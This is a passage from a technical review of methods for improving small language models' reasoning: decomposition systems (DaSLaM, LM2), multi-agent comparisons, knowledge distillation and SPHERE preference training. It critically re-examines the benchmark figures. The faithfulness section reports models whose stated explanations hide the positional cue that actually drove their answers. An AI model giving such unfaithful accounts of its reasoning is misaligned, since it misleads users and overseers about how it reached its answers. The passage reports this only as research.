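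In principle, a verifier can slow the accumulation of errors. In the five-step problem with 90% accuracy per step, a verifier might catch half of the mistakes and never reject a right answer. If the second try is also right 90% of the time, accuracy per step rises to 94.5%, and the chance of solving the whole problem rises from 59% to 75%. False alarms would reduce this benefit, since each one requires another round and may replace a right answer with a wrong one.

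There is a real risk that the verifier flags correct answers as wrong, because correct answers made up at most 10% of the 3,674 training examples GPT-4 produced for it. Juneja and colleagues do not report how often the verifier's labels are right. That figure would have been useful, since models of about this size without such training did very badly at finding errors in the ThinkSLM evaluation.

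### What LM2 achieved

LM2 averages 35.1% over the seven MATH categories, compared with 27.0% for DaSLaM and 19.3% for plain chain of thought. Its gains over DaSLaM are uneven. The score rises from 26.1% to 41.0% in number theory and from 18.2% to 34.0% in calculus, but only from 33.4% to 34.0% in algebra.

On MedQA, LM2 scores 57.1% and plain chain of thought 50.3%, which is encouraging because the decomposer learned only from mathematics. The abstract reports a gain of 9.7 points over the best competing method, but that method scored 52.3%, so the gain is 4.8 points.

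JEEBench provides the most detailed comparison. Juneja and colleagues split each of its three subjects into four question formats. The averages below, in per cent, give each format equal weight:

| System | Physics | Mathematics | Chemistry | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, chain of thought | 13.8 | 11.6 | 20.1 | 15.2 |
| GPT-3.5, LM2's answer template alone | 15.6 | 14.6 | 20.2 | 16.8 |
| DaSLaM | 24.0 | 16.8 | 12.4 | 17.7 |
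| LM2 | 27.5 | 18.3 | 32.3 | 26.0 |
| LM2 without the verifier | 18.8 | 14.8 | 19.2 | 17.6 |
| LM2 without the concepts | 15.6 | 12.3 | 14.7 | 14.2 |
| LM2 without PPO | 18.6 | 13.2 | 17.6 | 16.4 |
| GPT-4 | 30.2 | 22.9 | 37.9 | 30.4 |
| GPT-4, LM2's answer template alone | 41.2 | 27.3 | 42.5 | 37.0 |

The answer template is the structured format in which the solver model works. It adds less than two points for GPT-3.5, so most of LM2's improvement must come from the trained models. Removing any one of the three parts lowers the overall score almost to the level of plain chain of thought. Chemistry scores fall most, by 13 points without the verifier and more than 17 without the concepts.

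Without the list of concepts, LM2 does worse in chemistry than its solver model does alone. DaSLaM, which has no such list, also does poorly, scoring 14.6% on multiple-choice chemistry questions against 40.0% for plain chain of thought. Breaking down a problem does not help, and can do harm, when the difficulty is knowing which principle applies.

### Problems with the JEEBench figures

The LM² paper's abstract reports a gain of 7.71 points on JEEBench over the best competing method, while its results section reports an average improvement of 2.5 over DaSLaM. The difference seems to come mostly from chemistry. If each category is weighted equally, LM² leads DaSLaM by 8.3 points over all twelve categories and by 2.5 in physics and mathematics alone.

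A more serious problem is that DaSLaM's own scores changed between the papers. So did some of the scores for chain of thought and GPT-4:

| Method and category | 2023 paper | 2024 paper |
|---|---|---|
| DaSLaM, mathematics, multiple choice | 36.5 | 29.5 |
| DaSLaM, physics, integer answers | 22.5 | 15.7 |
| DaSLaM, mathematics, integer answers | 24.0 | 11.7 |
| Chain of thought, mathematics, integer answers | 20.0 | 10.8 |
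| GPT-4, mathematics, integer answers | 20.0 | 24.3 |

Juneja and colleagues do not explain the changes. With the 2023 figures, DaSLaM averages 23.7% in physics and mathematics, slightly ahead of LM2's 22.9%. LM2's advantage in those subjects therefore depends on which set of DaSLaM scores is right. Its advantage in chemistry is much larger, but the 2023 paper has no chemistry scores.

Some of the categories are also very small. The physics multiple-choice scores of 51.85% for LM2 and 55.5% for DaSLaM match 14 and 15 correct answers out of 27. Neither paper gives error bars.

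### Comparisons with GPT-4

JEEBench was hard even for GPT-4, the obvious model to beat in 2023. In *Have LLMs Advanced Enough?*, Arora, Singh and Mausam (2023) gave it 50 of the mathematics questions, and it solved close to 20%. According to the DaSLaM paper's abstract, text-davinci-003 with a decomposer can be competitive with GPT-4 or even better. On AQuA, DaSLaM scored 54.5% and GPT-4 scored 40.6%.

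That GPT-4 score matches the one in *AGIEval* (2023), a collection of tests based on human examinations, for GPT-4 prompted without a chain of thought. With a chain of thought, GPT-4 scored 73.2%. On MATH, it scored 35.7% without a chain of thought and 47.7% with one. The higher scores are the fairer comparison, because DaSLaM's solver model had its own chain of thought and a set of subquestions, and they are well above DaSLaM's.

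Juneja and colleagues were more careful in the body of the paper, where they wrote that their results "definitely do not claim any assumed superiority" over GPT-4. They saw the results as a sign of how much unused ability the older model had.

The LM2 experiments support a similar conclusion about GPT-4, which did better with a good prompt than LM2 did with a weaker solver model and two trained assistants. LM2 beats GPT-4 in three of the twelve JEEBench categories, one of them by 0.05 points. When GPT-4 is given only LM2's answer template, it beats the full LM2 system in eleven.

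Nobody can repeat these comparisons with the original solver model, text-davinci-003, because OpenAI withdrew it in January 2024. Small models also now outperform the full system on their own. *The Decomposition Tax* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemma-4-12B, which is slightly smaller than LM2's decomposer, solves 86.5% of a 200-question sample from MATH in a single call.

### Several models or one at the same cost

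For a problem with four subquestions, plain chain of thought needs one model call. DaSLaM needs seven: the first attempt, the list of subquestions, four answers and the final answer. LM2 needs at least 15, because each subquestion involves all three models. In both systems, six of the calls go to the expensive solver model.

Juneja and colleagues found that LM2 used fewer tokens than DaSLaM on 50 JEEBench questions. They counted only what the solver model wrote after its first attempt, and they acknowledge that both systems always use more tokens in total than plain chain of thought. Neither paper tests the simplest way to use the extra tokens, which is to run chain of thought several times and take the most common answer.

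In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) compared one model working alone with several copies working together, using newer reasoning models. Both setups had the same total number of thinking tokens, which make up the text a model writes while working towards an answer. The copies shared these tokens in one of five arrangements. In the arrangement most like DaSLaM, a planner divides the question into steps, a series of workers handle them, and another model call combines the results.

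With 1,000 thinking tokens, the single model averaged 41.8% and this arrangement 37.9%. With 5,000, they averaged 42.7% and 38.6%. Debate, in which two copies criticise each other's answers, came closer at 42.0%. With only 100 tokens, too few for useful reasoning, four of the five divided systems averaged higher than the single model. Tran and Kiela also tested the planner arrangement on damaged text, and it beat the single model when they masked 70% of the tokens or replaced them with random ones.

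They explain the general pattern with a result from information theory. A message written from a text cannot contain more information about the answer than the text itself, so every handover risks losing some of that information. A single model that uses its whole context well avoids that loss.

This is fairly strong evidence against dividing up a modern reasoning model's work by prompting alone. It is weaker evidence against LM2, because LM2's decomposer was trained using the solver model's responses and because the questions here were about chains of facts, not mathematics.

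The size of the loss depends on what each model is given. Bu and colleagues tested Gemma-3-12B on mathematics problems, and a single call solved 79.5% of them. When they ran the model as a four-stage pipeline, it solved 55.5% if every stage received the original problem, and 15.0% if each later stage received only the previous stage's output. DaSLaM and LM2 both give the solver model the original question again at the end, which looks like a sound decision.

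Cooperation between models sometimes works better than voting. In *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.1 70B, a non-reasoning model, on a broad set of multiple-choice questions. When several copies answered and then combined one another's answers, they scored 71.4%, compared with 68.7% for a majority vote with similar compute.

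That result is unusual among the nine studies that *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) re-examined. In 74% of the comparisons, systems of several models did no better than repeated sampling or a baseline with matched resources. But six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so the percentage is weak evidence about the field as a whole.

Decomposition helps most clearly on extremely long tasks. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) cites a system that completed a million steps without a mistake by treating each step as a separate task. An unchecked model that averaged only one error per million steps would finish a task that long without a mistake 37% of the time. The problems in MATH and JEEBench take far fewer steps.

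## What small models learn from larger models and from their own attempts

DaSLaM and LM2 call a large model several times for every question. A large model can instead help during training and leave the small one to answer alone. LCS2 had already used larger models to write training examples for SyReLM, DaSLaM and LM2. In **knowledge distillation**, a small "student" model learns to match the outputs of a larger "teacher". In *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) compared three versions of distillation on 19 tasks and concluded that students often become more accurate without adopting the teacher's way of reasoning.

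### Three ways to learn from a teacher

In the formulas below, x is a question, y is a solution, and S and T are the probabilities that the student and the teacher assign.

The simplest method is to fine-tune the student on the teacher's solutions. The loss is −log S(y | x), where y is the teacher's solution, so it falls as the student makes that solution more probable. The student learns which words the teacher chose, but not the probabilities the teacher gave to other words.

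The second method uses the teacher's probabilities too. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and is zero when they are the same. Distillation traditionally uses the forward version, KL(T ‖ S), which penalises the student for neglecting anything the teacher considers likely. Reverse KL swaps the two:

KL(S ‖ T) = Σ S(y) log (S(y) / T(y))

This penalises the student for writing things the teacher considers unlikely. The choice matters when the student is too small to copy everything. Suppose the teacher gives 49% to each of two good first steps, A and B, and 2% to a bad one, C:

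| Student | A | B | C | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreads its probability evenly | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Settles on one good step | 96% | 2% | 2% | 1.24 | 0.58 |

Forward KL favours the first student, although a third of its solutions would start badly. Reverse KL favours the second.

The third method, generalized knowledge distillation, deals with a different problem. A student that trains only on good solutions never sees its own mistakes, but at test time it has to continue from them. So the student writes some of the training solutions itself, and the teacher supplies the probabilities it would have given each token. The loss is

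(1 − λ) × D(T, S) on prepared solutions + λ × D(T, S) on the student's own solutions

Ramesh and colleagues set λ to 0.5, which gives the two parts equal weight. D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the average of KL(T ‖ M) and KL(S ‖ M), where M is the average of the two models' probabilities.

### What the students gained

The students were Qwen-2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and LLaMA-3 models with 1 and 3 billion. The teachers came from the same families and had up to 14 billion parameters. The tests covered six tasks in mathematics, eight in commonsense reasoning and five in following instructions. All were zero-shot, meaning the prompts contained no worked examples. The problems were still somewhat familiar, because the mathematical training set draws on the training questions of GSM8K and AQuA and on MAWPS, which includes MultiArith.

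The baseline was the same student after ordinary fine-tuning, which makes the comparison a fair one. These are the Qwen students' average scores on the mathematics tasks, in per cent, with gains in percentage points:

| Student | Fine-tuned | Best distilled version | Gain | Average gain over all teachers and methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 52.8 | 63.2 | 10.4 | 6.6 |
| 1.5 billion | 67.5 | 74.9 | 7.4 | 3.5 |
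| 3 billion | 71.5 | 76.9 | 5.4 | 4.0 |
| 7 billion | 77.8 | 78.0 | 0.2 | −0.1 |

The headline gains of 10.4 and 0.2 come from the best teacher and method for each student. The smallest student still gained 6.6 points on average, a good result for training that fits on one GPU. In commonsense reasoning, the best gain fell from 7.8 points for the smallest Qwen student to 1.9 for the largest.

Ramesh and colleagues report a Spearman correlation of −0.66 between a student's size and its gain in mathematics. This statistic compares rankings and runs from −1 to 1, so larger students clearly tended to gain less. But the 7-billion-parameter student was already within 1.5 points of its 14-billion-parameter teacher, so it had little to gain, and a much stronger teacher might have helped it more.

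With the student and method held fixed, replacing the 3-billion-parameter teacher with the 7-billion one raised the student's score in all six cases, by 1.0 to 6.4 points. Moving up to the 14-billion teacher made little difference and usually lowered the score slightly. The researchers conclude that teacher performance has minimal impact, citing a correlation of −0.01 between the student's gain and the teacher's own score. That conclusion is too strong, because the correlation pools all the students, and the larger students, which gain least, had only the stronger teachers.

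Later work suggests why a better teacher may not help. *The Quality-Utility Paradox*, an ICML 2026 paper, reports that when a stronger model corrects a small model's solutions, it also moves them away from the small model's usual style, which can outweigh the benefit of the better logic. Repairing the logic while keeping the original style solved the problem. Small student models also learn better from short solutions, according to research cited in *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026), although distilling long ones from strong reasoning models has become the main approach.

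Ramesh and colleagues also found no significant difference between the three methods on average in mathematics, but their test did not account for each method using the same students and teachers. Within each student-teacher pair, reverse KL beat training on the teacher's text in all eleven cases, by 0.9 to 6.3 points, so learning from the teacher's probabilities does seem to help.

Distillation could also make the student worse, lowering its performance by up to 40% when the teacher had not been fine-tuned on the task. The teacher was not necessarily bad at the task, because fine-tuning also teaches the expected answer format. Performance could also drop with a fine-tuned teacher. On HellaSwag, where the model picks one of four endings to a passage, the 3-billion-parameter student scored 81.9% after fine-tuning but 11.7% after generalized distillation from the 7-billion-parameter teacher.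 Guessing would give 25%, so the student was probably producing unusable answers.

Two further tests altered the teacher's raw scores for each token before training. Adding a little random noise lowered performance slightly. With a lot of noise (a standard deviation of 5), the smallest student's mathematics score fell from 55.9% to 5.9%. Ramesh and colleagues suggest that moderate noise may help generalisation, but they describe only declines in performance.

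The other test changed the temperature, a number that divides the raw scores before the model converts them to probabilities. If three tokens have scores of 4, 2 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives them probabilities of about 87%, 12% and 2%. A temperature of 2 gives 67%, 24% and 9%, and a temperature of 5 gives 47%, 32% and 21%. Increasing the temperature from 1 to 2 raised the 1.5-billion-parameter student's score from 65.1% to 66.9%, perhaps because it gave the teacher's second choices more weight. At a temperature of 5, the smallest student scored only 8.3%.

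### Matching the teacher's words

Ramesh and colleagues measured how often the student and teacher gave the same final answer (**agreement**) and how closely the wording of their steps matched (**reasoning fidelity**). Distillation raised both. With the smallest student and the 14-billion-parameter teacher, agreement on MultiArith rose from 73.7% to 84.7%, and fidelity on GSM8K rose from 47.3% to 51.4%.

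Neither measure predicted which students did well. On MultiArith, the correlation between agreement and performance was negative, at −0.63, and Ramesh and colleagues suggest that effective students depart from the teacher's outputs. But the teacher gets about 96% of MultiArith right and the best students about 97%, so they must agree on at least 93% of the questions. The negative correlation therefore makes sense only if "performance" means improvement, as it does in their analysis of student size. A simpler explanation is that the smallest students improved most and, on this benchmark, had the most room to disagree with the teacher.

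The correlations with fidelity were all close to zero or statistically insignificant. This is the main evidence for the claim that students gain accuracy without copying the teacher's reasoning, so a lot depends on how they measured fidelity. They used BLEU, a score developed for machine translation that counts the short runs of words two texts share. Their own examples show how badly it can mislead:

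| Problem | Student | Teacher | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin has 28 packages of gum with 4 pieces in each. How many pieces? | 28 × 4 = 56 | 28 × 4 = 112 | 0.79 |
| Of 310 students, 185 suggested mashed potatoes and the rest bacon. How many suggested bacon? | 310 − 185 = 125 | 185 + x = 310, so x = 310 − 185 = 125 | 0.13 |

The first student scores high despite an incorrect calculation. The second does the same subtraction as the teacher but scores low because it explains the subtraction differently. Ramesh and colleagues call the second student's steps "entirely different" from the teacher's, but only the wording differs.

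They also tried a second measure, which converts each response into a list of numbers representing its meaning and compares the lists. Its correlation with BLEU was 0.97, which they took as support for reporting BLEU alone. But the correlation shows only that the two measures rank responses in nearly the same order. Both can miss the same error, such as a single wrong number, which barely changes the wording or general meaning of a solution.

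### Valid steps and steps that matter

Even a perfect measure of similarity would not show whether the steps are valid or whether they produced the answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish these questions in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*. They call reasoning sound if it follows proper standards, such as logic. A **faithful** chain of thought must describe what actually led the model to its answer, so changing an important step should change the answer.

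A model can get the right answer despite an unsound step. In one example, a model has to find the perimeter of a right triangle with shorter sides of 5 and 12. It calculates the third side as 16, then uses the correct value of 13 without mentioning the mistake. An explanation can also be sound but have nothing to do with how the model chose its answer. In an experiment that Barez and colleagues describe, models often chose option B because the correct answer had been B in every example they were shown, but their explanations never mentioned this.

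One test for faithfulness is to delete or alter a step and see whether the answer changes. When researchers deleted "144 = 12 × 12" from a model's explanation of the square root of 144, the model still answered 12. The test is imperfect, since the answer may change only because the edited explanation is unlike the model's usual writing. Written steps may matter more on hard problems. Small models gained 59 points on calculation tasks when they used a chain of thought, which suggests that their steps often matter. The distillation study did not include such a test, so it cannot show whether its students' steps produced their answers.

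Reasoning steps that affect a model's answer can either reveal the answer or help the model work it out. In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave weaker models increasingly long parts of a stronger model's reasoning on AIME, an American mathematics competition. When the weaker models had to answer immediately, 94.5% of their first correct answers came only once the text contained the answer. When they could continue reasoning, 88% came before that point. The models used the text as a prompt and did not train on it, but a gain in accuracy after distillation could also come from either effect.

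### Better answers with worse steps

Checking the steps themselves gives more direct evidence. Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on solutions to MedQA questions that a DeepSeek model had written. They then had another language model check individual steps for factual errors, with instructions to ignore style and confidence. In per cent:

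| Model | Accuracy, single answer | Accuracy, majority of 64 answers | Steps with a factual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student before distillation | 72.9 | 74.7 | 30.6 |
| Student after distillation | 76.3 | 84.1 | 50.3 |
| Teacher | – | – | 17.3 |

The exact error rates depend on the model doing the checking, but the increase is convincing. Two clinical experts, who did not know which model had written each step, independently found a rise of about 13 percentage points. About a quarter of the increase in errors came from the 4.3% of solutions in the training data for which the teacher had seen the correct option and reasoned towards it.

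The corrected answers help explain how accuracy could still improve. Distillation turned 159 wrong majority votes into right ones, and in 123 of those cases the correct option had already been the student's second most common answer. Most corrections therefore needed only a small shift between options the student was already giving. Learning the teacher's style of explanation, including the medical facts it relies on, is harder.

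Results from a weaker student limit the finding. Distillation raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 48.6% to 67.6% and reduced its step errors from 56.5% to 49.1%. LCS2's smallest students, which also started from low scores and gained the most, may have learned some better reasoning too, but BLEU could not have detected it.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*, tested whether a student model's answers depended on the evidence it was given. Their 4-billion-parameter student answered questions about scientific papers and learned from a teacher's feedback on its answers, much as in the third method above. This distillation raised its accuracy from 49.0% to 52.4%. The researchers then changed the fact in each paper that determined the answer. On these altered papers, the student's accuracy was 44.5% before distillation and 39.2% after. Of the questions it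 had answered correctly from the original paper, it kept its old answer on 20.1% before distillation and 35.8% after.

The student had become more accurate but less responsive to what it was reading. Distillation does not have to reduce responsiveness, though. When Xu and colleagues showed the teacher exactly which passage mattered, the student reached 60.6% accuracy on the original papers and kept its old answer in only 14.8% of cases.

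### Learning from right and wrong attempts

A small model can also learn by comparing its own good and bad solutions. *Self-Evolved Preference Optimization for Enhancing Mathematical Reasoning in Small Language Models* (Singh, Chakraborty and Nambi, 2025) introduces SPHERE, a system that trains small models this way, starting from 18,644 problems with known answers.

Qwen2.5-7B solves each problem one step at a time, writing five candidates for the next step. A separate reward model scores each candidate by how likely it is to lead to the correct answer, with a bonus for progress since the previous step. SPHERE keeps the best and the worst candidate and discards the rest. By the end it has one solution built from the best steps and another built from the worst. The final answers determine what happens next:

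- A right solution and a wrong one make a training pair.
- When the model has failed to solve the problem, it sees its wrong solution again, with a prompt that there might be an error, and tries to correct it.
- When both solutions are right, which happened in 68% of cases, a 3-billion-parameter model attempts the problem with ten candidates per step, because it is more likely to make a plausible mistake.

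In one problem, 238 people attend a programme in a hall that seats 44. Sixty-one are parents and the rest are pupils, so there are 177 pupils. The solution built from the worst steps gave 194, which is 238 minus the number of seats instead of the number of parents.

The process produced 9,835 pairs. Nearly half came from the stage that uses the smaller model, and all depended on a ready-made reward model, so "self-evolved" is a generous description. But people didn't have to write or grade solutions.

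Training then uses **direct preference optimization** (DPO), which needs only the pairs. Let P be the probability that the model in training gives a solution, P₀ the probability from a frozen copy of the original model, c the preferred solution and r the rejected one. The loss is

−log σ(β log [P(c) / P₀(c)] − β log [P(r) / P₀(r)])

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) and β is 0.8. At the start both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred solution becomes twice as probable and the rejected one half as probable, the loss falls to 0.29. Only the difference counts, so the loss would fall just as far if the preferred solution became half as probable and the rejected one an eighth as probable.

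The table gives per cent accuracy before and after training. MATH-500 is a sample of MATH, and AMC is another American competition. Qwen2.5-7B, phi-4 and the DeepSeek model learned from their own attempts, and the other two models learned from Qwen2.5-7B's attempts.

| Model | MATH-500 | GSM8K | AIME | AMC | Olympiad problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.8 → 63.2 | 83.9 → 88.3 | 3.3 → 7.8 | 26.5 → 34.9 | 19.9 → 23.7 |
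| phi-4 (14 billion) | 66.6 → 70.0 | 88.3 → 93.5 | 6.7 → 8.9 | 39.8 → 54.2 | 30.4 → 30.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 85.8 → 87.4 | 85.7 → 89.3 | 21.1 → 23.3 | 67.5 → 78.3 | 39.5 → 40.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 24.4 → 28.2 | 47.8 → 58.9 | 0 → 0 | 2.4 → 9.6 | 7.6 → 7.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Math | 74.4 → 75.2 | 92.6 → 94.7 | 3.3 → 6.7 | 45.8 → 44.1 | 27.0 → 28.3 |

Most scores improve, some substantially, though Singh and colleagues' word "consistently" is slightly too strong. The AIME gains are small in absolute terms, with Qwen2.5-7B going from three correct answers out of 90 to seven. Singh and colleagues also report no comparison with ordinary fine-tuning on the correct solutions alone, so it is unclear how much the wrong ones contributed.

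The claim that these models can surpass GPT-4o also needs context, because Qwen2.5-7B-Math beat GPT-4o's 69.8% on MATH-500 both before and after training. GPT-4o's score of 72.3% on GSM8K is suspiciously low, well below what an 8-billion-parameter Llama scored in the ThinkSLM evaluation, and may reflect the prompt or the scoring.

Singh and colleagues also asked the models to review and correct their own solutions, and report that training significantly improves this ability. They compare the trained and untrained models after the review. Comparing each model's scores before and after its own review gives a different picture on MATH-500:

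| Model | Untrained, first attempt → after review | Trained, first attempt → after review |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.8 → 63.6 | 63.2 → 68.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 24.4 → 17.0 | 28.2 → 26.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Math | 74.4 → 73.4 | 75.2 → 71.0 |

Only Qwen2.5-7B benefits from checking its work. Training raises its first-attempt accuracy to about the level the untrained version reached on its second attempt. The other two models do worse after reviewing their answers, before and after training. On GSM8K, the trained mathematics model drops from 94.7% to 87.7% after review. The prompt includes a warning about a possible error even when there is none, which probably leads the models to change right answers.

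SPHERE counts a solution as correct if its final answer is correct, so a solution with a false step can still become the preferred one. The reward model gives some protection, but it also scores steps by whether they seem likely to lead to the right answer. In the medical study by Jiang and colleagues, the share of steps with a factual error rose from 22.1% to 37.5% after distillation, even on the 784 questions that the student answered correctly both before and after. Correct answers are less likely to contain false steps in arithmetic, because a wrong step usually makes the answer wrong. On GSM8K, the error rate was 6.7% for the original student and 11.3% for the distilled one.
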